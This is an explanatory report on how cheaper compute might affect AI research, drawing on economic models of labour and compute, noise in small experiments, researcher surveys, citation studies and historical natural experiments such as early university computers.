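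Better tools don't necessarily lead researchers to explore more widely. In the model in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), researchers combine existing ideas, and those who use more AI choose ideas that are closer together. Up to a point, AI still speeds up the growth of knowledge because it makes combining ideas easier. Beyond that point, in one of the simulations, using more AI slows that growth. The slowdown is a theoretical possibility that depends on the chosen parameters, but cheap training with ready-made recipes could have a similar effect.

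The exponent φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Existing ideas can help, but the easiest discoveries also tend to come first, so later ones are harder to find. Jones (1995) concludes in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that the long-run rate of growth depends on factors such as population growth. In such a model, a one-time increase in the number of researchers speeds up progress only temporarily, but it leaves the field permanently ahead of where it would have been.

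*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that AI research effort and algorithmic efficiency (the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability) both triple every year. If so, by a rough calculation, permanently doubling research effort would eventually put the field about seven and a half months ahead of where it would otherwise be. Cheap access would make progress permanently faster only if it kept bringing in more effort every year. Doubling research effort would also take a great many newcomers, because the total includes the laboratories' compute.

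### False successes

In the models so far, people recognise the best idea when they test it. Suppose instead that they test 1,000 useless ideas and accept any result that chance would produce only 5% of the time. About 50 will pass.

With a standard deviation in loss of 0.008 between repeated runs of a 300-million-parameter model, the luckiest of 1,000 useless ideas would appear to lower the loss by about 3.24 × 0.008, or 0.026, which is more than many real improvements achieve.

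Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 ideas really do lower the loss by 0.005. If each idea gets one run and the baseline is already known precisely, a real improvement has only about a 15% chance of passing. One or two will pass, along with about 50 false successes. Running each of these roughly 51 candidates another 20 times, along with 20 new baseline runs for comparison, takes about 1,040 runs. This costs about as much as the original search, or about $17,000 at the 45-minute price. Even then, a real improvement of 0.005 has only about an even chance of showing up as a difference of at least two standard errors.

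Large improvements are much easier to find. If the 10 good ideas lowered the loss by 0.02, about eight would pass the first test, and two more runs of each candidate would rule out nearly all the false ones. Noise is therefore less of a problem if the tail is heavy and the important discoveries are big. But if progress comes from many small gains, cheap trials can produce candidates faster than anyone can check them.

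A common safeguard is to hide some of the data from the person choosing the method. In TasteVal, researchers see their scores on validation data, but their final result comes from separate test data. This makes it harder to win with a method that just happened to suit the validation data.

Experimenters can also save compute by predicting which ideas are worth running. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) studies AI research agents that can propose far more experiments than they can run. Using a language model to choose among the proposals raised the agent's average score on a machine learning benchmark from 0.684 to 0.711. Letting the language model also run small pilot experiments raised it to 0.729. The gains are modest, but they suggest that better judgement can replace some compute.

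### Research labour and experiment compute

How much judgement and effort can replace compute is the main question behind a formula that Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply to AI companies:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is effective research effort, K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour, and γ is the weight given to compute. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits research. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), the Cobb–Douglas function.

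The table starts with one unit each of labour and compute, weighted equally, so F is 1. Labour then increases while compute stays fixed.

| σ | F with ten times the labour | F with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | unlimited |
| 1 | 3.2 | unlimited |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Close to 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The value of 0.7 is an estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI, which used it as a guide because there was no good estimate for AI research. Manufacturing is a weak guide to AI research, but if the value is right, the table shows that even an unlimited supply of researchers could speed up research only fivefold without more compute.

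If labour and compute are substitutes, many skilled people with small budgets can together rival a laboratory with a large cluster. If they are complements, people with little compute add little, but cheap compute is more valuable to those who have hardly any. For example, if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, a university group with one unit of labour and a tenth of a unit of compute raises its research effort by 83% by doubling its compute, but by only 5% by doubling its staff. The need for compute, which sceptics often cite as a reason to expect little from outsiders, is therefore also a reason to expect a lot from giving them more of it.

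Even with unlimited compute, research capacity would be limited if only people could do some of the tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this case. With σ at 0.5, research capacity can't exceed four times the human labour if AI does half the tasks, or 100 times if it does nine-tenths.

### Estimates for AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared changes in compute per researcher with changes in the price of labour relative to compute. Their estimate was 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

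They then tried a second version, reasoning that experiments have to grow along with the largest models. It replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its models. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

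A simplified example shows how the same data can give both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same, and companies respond by using 100 times as much compute per researcher. That strong response to the price implies a σ of 2. But suppose the largest models also become 100 times bigger. A near-frontier experiment then costs ten times as much as before, and each researcher still runs the same number of them. Companies have not replaced any of these more expensive experiments with labour, which implies a σ of 0.

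The right version therefore depends on whether small experiments remain informative as the largest models grow. Whitfill and Wu include a factor for this. If results carry over from experiments a thousandth of the size, a company can run a thousand times as many. A constant factor doesn't change σ, but it matters greatly to outsiders, who can afford only the small experiments.

The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which probably explains much of the near-perfect fit.

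The estimate from the first version is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers σ to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Calculating the price of compute differently lowers it to 0.89, which would make the two inputs complements, although Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as giving similar results.

Later work has not produced a better estimate of σ. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, take the Cobb–Douglas case, where σ is 1, and use OpenAI's spending to estimate the weight on compute at about 0.67. Doubling experiment compute would then raise research effort by 59%, and doubling the number of researchers would raise it by 26%. This assumes that the company divides its money efficiently in a competitive market, which is doubtful when one firm dominates the supply of chips. Ho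 and Whitfill add that their measure of research effort leaves out academics and other outsiders, even though OpenAI often draws on academic work. The method therefore can't measure the outsiders' contribution.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, reviewed the evidence in September 2026 and called the 2025 estimates of σ inconclusive. They would like laboratories to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper version would use AI systems as the labour. Asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper still.

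Spending patterns suggest that experiment compute is hard to do without. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. This is far from the ratio that Whitfill and Wu used, partly because the estimate counts any training that did not directly produce a public model as experimental. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two smaller Chinese companies, also use much more compute on experiments than on final runs, even though they can copy published methods from richer competitors.

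TasteVal offers more direct evidence that skill can replace compute, at least on a small scale. Each researcher, human or AI, gets up to 40 hours on one H100, worth about $110, and tells the same coding agent what to run. Jaffe and Sherburn measure skill by how much GPU time a researcher needs to reach a given score. The best AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 times as high on this measure as the best human experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). So good judgement can be worth as much as doubling the GPU time. However, Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to give quick feedback on a single H100, so the result is only weak evidence about whether skill can replace experiments at the frontier.

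### Cloud computing and start-ups

Cheaper trials can also change who experiments and what they try. In *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (2018), Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf studied what happened after Amazon began renting out computing over the internet in 2006. Until then, an internet start-up had to buy servers before it knew whether anyone wanted its product. Renting cost more per unit of computing, but founders could test an idea first and pay for large amounts only if it worked.

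One of their examples shows why lowering the cost of a first stage brings in riskier projects. A start-up needs $4 million for a first stage and, if that succeeds, $10 million for a second. The second stage has a 40% chance of producing a company worth $100 million, so reaching it is worth $40 million minus the $10 million cost, or $30 million. The first stage is therefore worth funding only if its chance of success is at least 4/30, or 13.3%. If the first stage costs $2 million instead, the threshold falls to 6.7%, so a project with a 10% chance becomes worth funding even though it will probably fail.

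Ewens and colleagues compared industries that could benefit from cloud computing, such as software and online retail, with others that could not, such as drugs and semiconductors. Their data covered 8,961 start-ups that received their first venture capital between 2002 and 2010. In the industries that benefited, first investments shrank by 15 to 27% relative to those in the other industries. The number of start-ups receiving first investments rose from about 375 a year to more than 700 in the industries that benefited, and from 350 to 450 in the others. Founders in the industries that benefited were younger and less likely to have started a company before.

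More of these start-ups failed, but the ones that raised a second round had gained 15 to 20% more in value than comparable companies in other industries. This suggests that investors were backing more long shots, not simply worse companies. Investors also supervised these start-ups less closely and were less likely to take a board seat.

Cloud computing made it cheaper to run a start-up's first test, but not to build a large company. Start-ups that survived three years or more raised as much in total as before. Rented GPUs have a similar effect on AI research. Someone with little experience can test an odd idea for $16, but testing it on a frontier model still takes a very large budget.

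The study also points to a possible drawback. Investment shifted towards industries where early tests are quick and informative, and complex technologies such as cancer therapies and renewable energy received a smaller share, although funding for the other industries did not fall. In AI, cheap access to computing could similarly favour ideas that researchers can judge from a short training run over those that pay off only at large scale.

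The comparison has limits. Ewens and colleagues measured investments and company values, not inventions, and two of them advise and invest in a venture capital firm that supplied some of the data. Founders and investors can also get rich if an unlikely venture succeeds, while someone who publishes a better training method for free may gain little besides a reputation.

### What each model predicts

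Several of these models could be right at once, since a field can have both a heavy tail and a lot of duplication. Researchers could test each model's predictions against records of experiments.

| Model | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Thin-tailed search | Each tenfold increase in trials improves the best result by less than the last |
| Heavy-tailed search | A few discoveries account for most of the progress, and large ones keep appearing as trials increase |
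| Duplication | The number of distinct methods people try grows more slowly than the number of people |
| False successes | Many reported gains disappear when others repeat the experiment, especially small gains based on one run |
| Labour and compute as complements | Discoveries come mainly from groups with more compute, and small groups improve sharply when they get more |
| Labour and compute as substitutes | Skilled groups with small budgets keep finding methods that large laboratories adopt |
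| Cheaper first trials | More newcomers, more failures and a few larger successes, with more work on ideas that are quick to test |

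## Surveys of researchers and studies of their publications

Cheaper compute most helps researchers whose work is limited by a lack of it. Four surveys between 2021 and 2024 asked people who work on AI what held them back or how many GPUs they could use. Other studies compare the hardware reported in papers with how often those papers are accepted, cited or given awards. Almost everyone surveyed or studied had already published or held an AI job, so the evidence largely leaves out people who were kept out of the field by a lack of compute.

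### Compute, talent and data

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ran the largest of the four surveys. For *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) compiled a list of about 31,000 people. Most were researchers at US institutions who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and the rest were AI engineers in industry. In total, 410 people completed the survey and another 123 completed part of it, mostly in June 2022.

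The respondents put people ahead of compute. Each considered the project that had contributed most to their field, and 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If the budget of their current project doubled, 52% would first hire somebody, while about a fifth would first buy compute. They had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute.

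Researchers ranked compute below other needs in these answers, but many still lacked enough for some projects. In the previous two years, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because of insufficient compute, and revisions because of a shortage of researchers were about as common. The question about a doubled budget also offered two ways to spend on people (researchers, or programmers and engineers) but only one way to buy compute, which may have raised the total for hiring.

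Heavy users of compute were the exception. Gelles and colleagues asked researchers how many GPU-hours their most compute-intensive project had taken, and how worried they were that a lack of compute would limit their contribution to AI over the next decade. Those who had used more were more worried, and academics near the top of the range were the most worried. Heavy users had also changed their plans more often because they lacked compute and, according to CSET's summary, more often chose compute as a top budget priority.

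This pattern fits the economic model in which labour and compute are complements. In 2022 most respondents apparently saw skilled people as the scarcer input, while heavy users of compute saw compute as scarcer. Anyone who wants to test pretraining methods is likely to be a heavy user, so the average answer is a poor guide to their needs.

The survey predates ChatGPT, and its forecast that compute would become less important now looks doubtful. While 59% of respondents strongly agreed that compute had driven AI progress in the past decade, only 40% strongly agreed that it would in the next. For better algorithms, the share who strongly agreed was 31% for the past decade and 53% for the next. Companies still act as if compute is just as important, and according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, the training compute of notable AI models has been doubling about every five months.

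### How many GPUs researchers could use

*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports a July 2021 survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Of the 229 people who said how many GPUs they had access to, 62% had fewer than eight. But the average was about 49, because 15 people had more than 100 each and together accounted for 86% of the GPUs reported.

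Among all 312 respondents, 57% had been unable to run an important experiment in the previous year for lack of compute. That seems to contradict CSET's result, but Lee and colleagues did not ask about shortages of people or data, so respondents could not rank compute against them. Their survey was also partly about the cost of computing, which may have attracted people with complaints about it. Researchers at small companies had few GPUs but the least trouble running their experiments, so whether researchers are short of compute depends on their projects as well as how many chips they have.

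Neither survey found a clear gap between universities and companies. Academics in the CSET survey had spent less money on compute but reported about as many GPU-hours. But an hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on an H100, so researchers who report equal GPU-hours may have used very different amounts of compute. Lee and colleagues attribute industry's apparent advantage mostly to a few people with very large clusters.

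*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 50 academics at 35 institutions about the GPUs they could use for a single experiment. Respondents could typically use four GPUs for days at a time, and the best equipped could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. Most used their GPUs for fine-tuning, running existing models or training small ones, and 17% pretrained models with fewer than a billion parameters. The survey recruited through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, and 17% of the sample is only eight or nine people, so this percentage is rough.

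Khandelwal and colleagues then timed a few training steps for several well-known models on such hardware and extrapolated to the full run. The table gives their estimates for four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, and adds the cost of renting the H100s at $2.74 an hour.

| Parameters | Time on four A100s | Time on eight H100s | Cost of renting the H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 12 days | 3 days | about $1,600 |
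| 1 billion | 18 days | 4 days | about $2,100 |
| 2.8 billion | 71 days | 15 days | about $7,900 |
| 6.9 billion | 170 days | 32 days | about $16,800 |

These times assume the best software settings. With default settings, the 1-billion-parameter model would take 41 days on four A100s instead of 18. Khandelwal and colleagues found the faster settings by testing up to 22 combinations of memory-saving techniques for each model and set of GPUs. A group that knows how to do this can get more than twice as much training from the same chips.

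A university group with four A100s can therefore pretrain a 1-billion-parameter model, but an experiment requires more than one run. Training two copies with a new method and two without would take 72 days. Renting eight H100s would cut that to 16 days and cost about $8,400, but 85% of the academics in the survey had no budget for cloud computing.

Buying chips can cost universities less than renting them. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a machine with eight A100s at less than $200,000, compared with about $650,000 to reserve one from Amazon for five years. Even at Massed Compute's October 2026 price of $1.35 per GPU-hour, five years of constant use would cost about $473,000. A group that needed the machine less than about 42% of the time would pay less by renting at that rate, even before counting the electricity and repairs that come with owning one. *The Future of Artificial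 Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) similarly describes public cloud computing as "prohibitively expensive" for leading-edge research but attractive for short periods of heavy use.

Published papers provide more recent data on hardware. For *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) collected 13,921 papers from three leading NLP conferences. Where a paper gave enough detail, they calculated the peak speed of its largest set of GPUs. The median rose from about 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, which is the peak speed of four A100s. Only 12% of the 2025 papers that reported how many GPUs they used had nine or more.

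The computing speed available for the typical NLP paper grew nearly 14-fold from 2020 to 2025, mainly because researchers had newer chips and more often used three to eight of them together. If the training compute of notable AI models doubled every five months over the same period, it grew about 4,000-fold, so researchers could do much more than before and still fall far behind the frontier.

Public computing has reached some universities much more than others. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users on US national research systems between 2014 and 2023, and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Research money is also becoming more concentrated. At 57 US computing departments, annual research spending at the 90th percentile recently rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in a single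 year, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles hardly changed.

Surveys of published researchers miss people earlier in their careers. *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026) describes students who had only personal laptops and learned machine learning mainly as formulas. One junior developer missed a deadline at work because they lacked practical experience with GPUs. Cheap access could help such people learn to train models, even if it had no effect on what established researchers discover.

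### Who gained when AI research began to need more compute

In 2012 a neural network trained on GPUs won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, with results that surprised many researchers. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, then spread quickly, and AI research began to need far more compute. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) examined who gained and who lost, using 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019.

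A simple comparison of the years before and after 2012 would mix the effect of deep learning with everything else that changed. Ahmed and Wahed instead estimated how many papers each group would have had at AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off. Their method, called generalised synthetic control, has four steps:

1. Find the trends shared by 47 conferences in fields that deep learning had hardly affected, such as mobile computing.
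2. Use the years before 2012 to measure how closely each of ten AI conferences followed those trends.
3. Project the trends forward to predict each group's papers at the AI conferences after 2012.
4. Subtract the prediction from the actual number.

The prediction for conference i in year t is

α_i + η_t + λ_i f_t + βx_it

Here α_i is the conference's usual level, η_t is a change common to all conferences that year, f_t stands for the shared trends, and λ_i measures how strongly the conference follows them. The term x_it is the conference's total number of papers, and β is the effect of that total.

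The table shows the average differences for large technology companies and for universities grouped by QS world ranking. A paper counts for a group if at least one author belongs to it.

| Group | Papers per AI conference per year, relative to the prediction |
|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (not statistically significant) |
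| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (not statistically significant) |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 |

Companies published more conference papers mainly by working with universities. Papers with both company and university authors rose by about 41 per conference, while papers by company authors alone rose by 8. Most of the extra joint papers involved universities in the top 50. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) examined 20,549 papers from two AI conferences and found that academics led most of the collaborations. Some of industry's apparent rise may therefore be academic research that used company resources.

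Ahmed and Wahed checked the result for large technology companies by treating 2009 as the year of the change, and found no significant effect between then and 2012. They also found no significant effect at software engineering conferences. When they divided the credit for each paper among its authors, universities ranked 51–200 also showed a decline.

Ahmed and Wahed describe the lower-ranked universities as "crowded out", but the figures show only that these universities published less than the model predicted. They may still have published more than before. The method also can't separate the effect of compute from the effects of the other things deep learning required. Large companies had more data as well as more GPUs, and were hiring specialists away from universities.

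The evidence that compute was responsible is weaker. At two AI conferences, abstracts from large companies and top universities mentioned GPUs more often, while those from lower-ranked universities more often mentioned older methods and computational cost. Ahmed and Wahed also show that companies gained most in the years when the leading models used the most compute, but many other things were growing then too.

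Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, compared research topics instead of universities, using about 1.2 million publications in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning between 2012 and 2021. When words related to compute became 10% more common in a subfield's abstracts, the share of papers written only by academics fell by 1.7%, and by 2.8% in language modelling. The word list is a rough measure, since it includes "size", "days" and "costs" as well as "GPU", although other lists gave similar results. The share also falls when an academic team adds a company co-author, so the fall overstates any departure of academics from these topics.

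Academics also did more work on models that companies had pretrained. At NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, the number of papers studying Google's language model BERT and related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. Much of this work explained or adapted an existing model, which does more to spread earlier advances than to make new ones, though some of it produced new methods.

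The growing role of companies could slow diffusion as well. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that about 81% of all-academic teams released their code, compared with about 49% of all-industry teams. The estimates are based on a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models.

Both studies cover a period when AI research came to need more compute, and falling prices may not simply reverse the effects of that change. For example, a university that lost its deep learning specialists to a company can't replace them by renting GPUs.

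### GPUs, acceptance and citations

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, studied 6,517 papers about foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. They started with 5,889 such papers from the 34,828 that eight leading conferences accepted from 2022 to 2024, added 751 that were rejected by or withdrawn from one of those conferences, ICLR, and removed 123 duplicates. In late 2024, they also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers.

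The median accepted paper used four GPUs, the same number as in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey. The mean was 46 because a few papers used huge clusters. Only about one paper in six gave a number. Hao and colleagues could compare the published figure with the author's own answer for 140 papers, and 46% of the authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported. Some had not counted experiments that were left out of the final version.

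GPU use did not differ significantly between academic and industry papers. Papers on pretraining used significantly more GPUs than papers on fine-tuning or on running finished models. Only 13% of the papers were mainly about pretraining.

The number of GPUs correlated only modestly with citations. Total computing speed, which also accounts for the speed of each chip, correlated more strongly. The link with acceptance is more doubtful. Rejected papers at ICLR had used fewer GPUs on average than accepted ones, but the two distributions were very similar. The project's web page, *Chasing Compute*, still presents a correlation with acceptance as a main finding, while the paper's abstract mentions citations instead. The other seven conferences don't publish their rejected papers, so there is no way to check whether the small difference at ICLR is typical.

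Researchers often think reviewers favour large experiments. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 34% of respondents often or always felt the research community would have valued their work more if they had had more compute. COLM, a conference on language modelling, tells its reviewers that most researchers lack large-scale compute and that the conference has to "make a bet" on some small-scale results. The ICLR comparison suggests that any advantage from more GPUs is small, but it can't rule out a bias against particular kinds of paper.

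In a more detailed study of citations in NLP, Chen and colleagues found that the best-equipped fifth of papers in each year from 2020 to 2023 had 84–90% of the reported computing speed but received only 27–32% of the citations. That is more than the roughly 20% they would have received if hardware were unrelated to citations, but about 70% of citations still went to the other papers.

Some of that advantage could come from popular topics or larger teams. Chen and colleagues therefore ranked each paper against others on the same topic from the same year, and adjusted for the conference, the size of the team and the number of organisations involved. Ten times the computing speed was associated with a citation rank 3.5 percentile points higher (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8). When they ranked papers across a wider field, the estimate was 1.3 points and could have been due to chance.

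Computing speed explained less than 0.5 per cent of the variation in citation rank beyond what the other factors explained, so it is almost useless for predicting which papers will be highly cited. Extra GPUs may still have an effect, because a real benefit can be small compared with the other differences between papers.

The benefit looks larger when measured by number of citations than by citation rank. In one of Chen and colleagues' models, ten times the computing speed was associated with 61% more citations. Much of this increase doesn't show up in rank, because a paper already near the top can gain hundreds of citations and move up by only a point or two. If a few discoveries account for most progress, as in the heavy-tailed model of search, the number of citations may be the more relevant measure, although a handful of famous papers can strongly affect it.

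Peak speed is also a poor measure of compute because it leaves out how long the GPUs ran. Eight H100s count the same whether a team used them for an hour or for three months. Papers that rely on a company's model over the internet may report no GPUs, even though the work used plenty of compute in the company's data centre.

### Projects that researchers never start

Researchers who can't get more compute may choose projects that don't need it, so these results don't necessarily mean that most researchers have little use for more. One respondent to the CSET survey wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things." Gelles and colleagues offer this self-selection as one explanation for why heavy users were the most worried.

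Suppose 100 researchers want to design new architectures, but only 20 have enough GPUs. The other 80 turn to fine-tuning and manage well with four GPUs each. A survey would find that most researchers have enough compute and that heavy users want more. It would find the same if those 80 had never wanted to design architectures.

Some evidence suggests that researchers adjust their plans to the hardware they have. Khandelwal and colleagues report that most of their respondents would run more expensive experiments if they could, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing at three out of five or lower. But respondents can say they want more GPUs without giving anything up. When CSET asked about a doubled budget, respondents had to choose how to use it, and most chose to hire. However, many of them may have been planning only the kinds of project they already did, in which case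 their answers would reflect past shortages. A better test would be to give some researchers cheap compute and see whether they change the direction of their work.

Citation studies have a similar problem, because they include only published projects. This can make compute look less useful than it is. If a paper with small experiments needs a better idea to get past reviewers, the low-budget papers that are published will have better ideas on average, and will earn more citations for that reason. There is also a bias in the other direction, because well-known groups tend to have more GPUs and would attract citations anyway. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for the earlier records of authors and institutions, their estimate fell only from 3.1 to 2.7 percentile points, but they could not adjust for the quality of the idea.

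### What citations measure

A citation shows that somebody used or discussed a paper, not that the paper contained a discovery. Researchers cite the models, datasets and software they use, so someone who releases a popular model can collect thousands of citations without having introduced a new method. Those citations are better evidence of how widely the model spread than of a discovery. Papers also keep their citations when the improvements they reported fail in later tests.

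Citation habits may also favour large companies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), a study of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, reports that industry-funded papers increasingly cite each other. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) finds that papers with high computing demands cite academic work less than other papers do. Academics may therefore get less credit than they deserve when a company builds on their ideas, and they get no citation if the company uses an idea in a model but publishes nothing about the method.

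## Natural experiments: what happened when research tools became easier to get

Several research tools have become easier to get through what economists call natural experiments, events that resemble an experiment but happen by chance. American universities got their first computers years apart. Patent agreements gave academics cheap access to some engineered mice but not others. The price of satellite images fell sharply, and hackers turned a games accessory into a cheap motion sensor. Nobody appears to have run a deliberate experiment with compute, giving it cheaply to some researchers and not to others to see how their work changes.

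### How a difference-in-differences comparison works

If universities with more GPUs publish more AI papers, the reason may be that rich universities can afford both GPUs and good researchers. A difference-in-differences analysis deals with this by comparing changes over time. Suppose one university publishes 100 papers a year before it gets a computing cluster and 150 afterwards, while a similar university without one goes from 80 to 110 over the same years. The first university gained 50 and the second gained 30, so the estimated effect of the cluster is 20 papers a year.

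Comparing each university with its own past removes the effect of lasting differences between the two universities, such as wealth and reputation. Subtracting the second university's growth from the first's removes the effect of anything that influenced both, such as a boom in research funding. A simple correlation removes neither, so it is weaker evidence of cause.

The method still assumes that both universities would have grown by the same amount without the cluster. Nobody can observe that, although similar growth in earlier years makes it more believable. Ahmed and Wahed's synthetic control of AI conferences depends on a similar assumption.

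### The first computers at American universities

In *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, Aldighieri and Malpassi traced 2,200 computer installations at 184 American research universities up to 1971. They linked these installations to about 650,000 papers that the universities' researchers published between 1940 and 1970.

Computers were so expensive that when a university got one often depended on luck. A UNIVAC I, an early commercial computer, cost $1.5 million in 1951, or about $15 million in 2025 dollars. Universities commonly paid with special grants or waited for a donation. New York University got a UNIVAC I in November 1952 through a joint venture with the Atomic Energy Commission, while the University of Chicago got the same model in May 1958 as a gift from the manufacturer. Chicago's record over the five and a half years in between gives some idea of how New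 York University might have developed without a computer. Researchers without a computer on campus could rarely make up for it by using one elsewhere. Some universities sent work to a centre at UCLA by telephone or post, but their staff had to travel there to debug a program.

A university that was expanding anyway might have been quicker to get a computer. Aldighieri and Malpassi therefore added a third comparison, between subjects. They searched papers from 1940 to 1944, before digital computers, for terms referring to things like mechanical calculators and calculation by hand. They classed a subject as calculation-heavy if its papers used these terms more than the median for its branch of science. The table uses invented numbers to show how this triple-difference design works.

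| University and subjects | Papers before | Papers after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New computer, calculation-heavy subjects | 100 | 150 | +50 |
| New computer, other subjects | 100 | 120 | +20 |
| No computer yet, calculation-heavy subjects | 100 | 125 | +25 |
| No computer yet, other subjects | 100 | 115 | +15 |

At the university with the new computer, calculation-heavy subjects gained 30 more papers than other subjects. At the university without one, they gained 10 more, perhaps because those subjects were growing everywhere. The estimated effect of the computer is the difference, 20 papers. A general expansion of the university would have added papers in both kinds of subject, so it cancels out.

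In symbols, the design is

Y_ust = Σ_k β_k D_utk E_s + α_ut + γ_st + δ_us + ε_ust

Y_ust is an outcome, such as the number of papers, for university u, subject s and year t. E_s is 1 for calculation-heavy subjects and 0 for others. D_utk is 1 if the university installed its first computer k years before year t, so β_k is the effect after k years. The term α_ut controls for anything that affected a whole university in a given year, γ_st for national trends in a subject, and δ_us for a university's lasting strength in a subject. The last term, ε_ust, is the unexplained remainder.

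The choice of comparison group was critical. Aldighieri and Malpassi compared universities that had just installed a computer only with those that did not yet have one. A conventional regression also compares them with universities that already had computers. The benefits at those universities were still growing each year, so new adopters seemed to fall behind, and the regression gave effects with the wrong sign.

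### More papers, and better ones

The table gives the estimated effect ten years after installation on calculation-heavy subjects relative to others.

| Outcome | Physical sciences | Social sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | +15% | +10% |
| Citations per paper | +22% | +32% |

Output and citations both rose, which suggests that computers let researchers do valuable work they could not have done before. If computers had only made ordinary papers easier to produce, the average paper would probably have earned fewer citations. The estimates for the life and health sciences were too imprecise to show an effect. Few researchers in those fields had relied on heavy calculation, and they were slower to adopt computers.

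The evidence on outstanding papers is weaker. Papers that mentioned computers were nearly 50% more likely to be among the top 1% by citations in their subfield and year (about 2.8% instead of 1.9%). This correlation adjusts for the author, university, topic and year, but researchers may have used scarce computer time on their most promising projects. Researchers who used computers were also unusually successful, receiving 4.3 times as many citations over their careers as similar researchers who did not.

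For the physical sciences, the triple-difference estimate is an increase of only 2% in top-1% papers after ten years. Aldighieri and Malpassi call the effect large, but it is far smaller than the 15% rise in total papers. The two percentages may not be fully comparable, because a single university produces very few top papers in a subfield in any year. Taken at face value, they imply that computers increased the number of good papers much more than the number of exceptional ones. If a few large discoveries account for most progress, as in the heavy-tailed model of search, the effect on top papers matters more than the effect on total papers.

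The triple-difference design measures only the gap between subjects, so it can't show how much a whole university gained. Aldighieri and Malpassi also estimated the effect on each subfield separately. In the physical and social sciences, output rose by about 31% in subfields near the 90th percentile of reliance on calculation and by about 17% in those near the 10th. Citations per paper rose by 51% in the first group and 24% in the second. Part of the 17% may reflect universities that were growing for other reasons. The difference in output between the two groups, about 12% (1.31/1.17), is harder to explain that way and is close to the triple-difference result.

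### How computers changed the direction of research

Aldighieri and Malpassi used a machine learning model to classify papers by type of research. In 1951–1969, about 48% of the work was empirical, 18% theoretical, 11% about methods and 1% simulation. After a university installed a computer, the shares of methods and simulation rose, and the share of theory probably did too. The empirical share fell, although the number of empirical papers kept rising. Methods papers focused more on algorithms and programming. Theorists did more work on subjects such as plasma physics, whose equations scientists had long known but could not solve.

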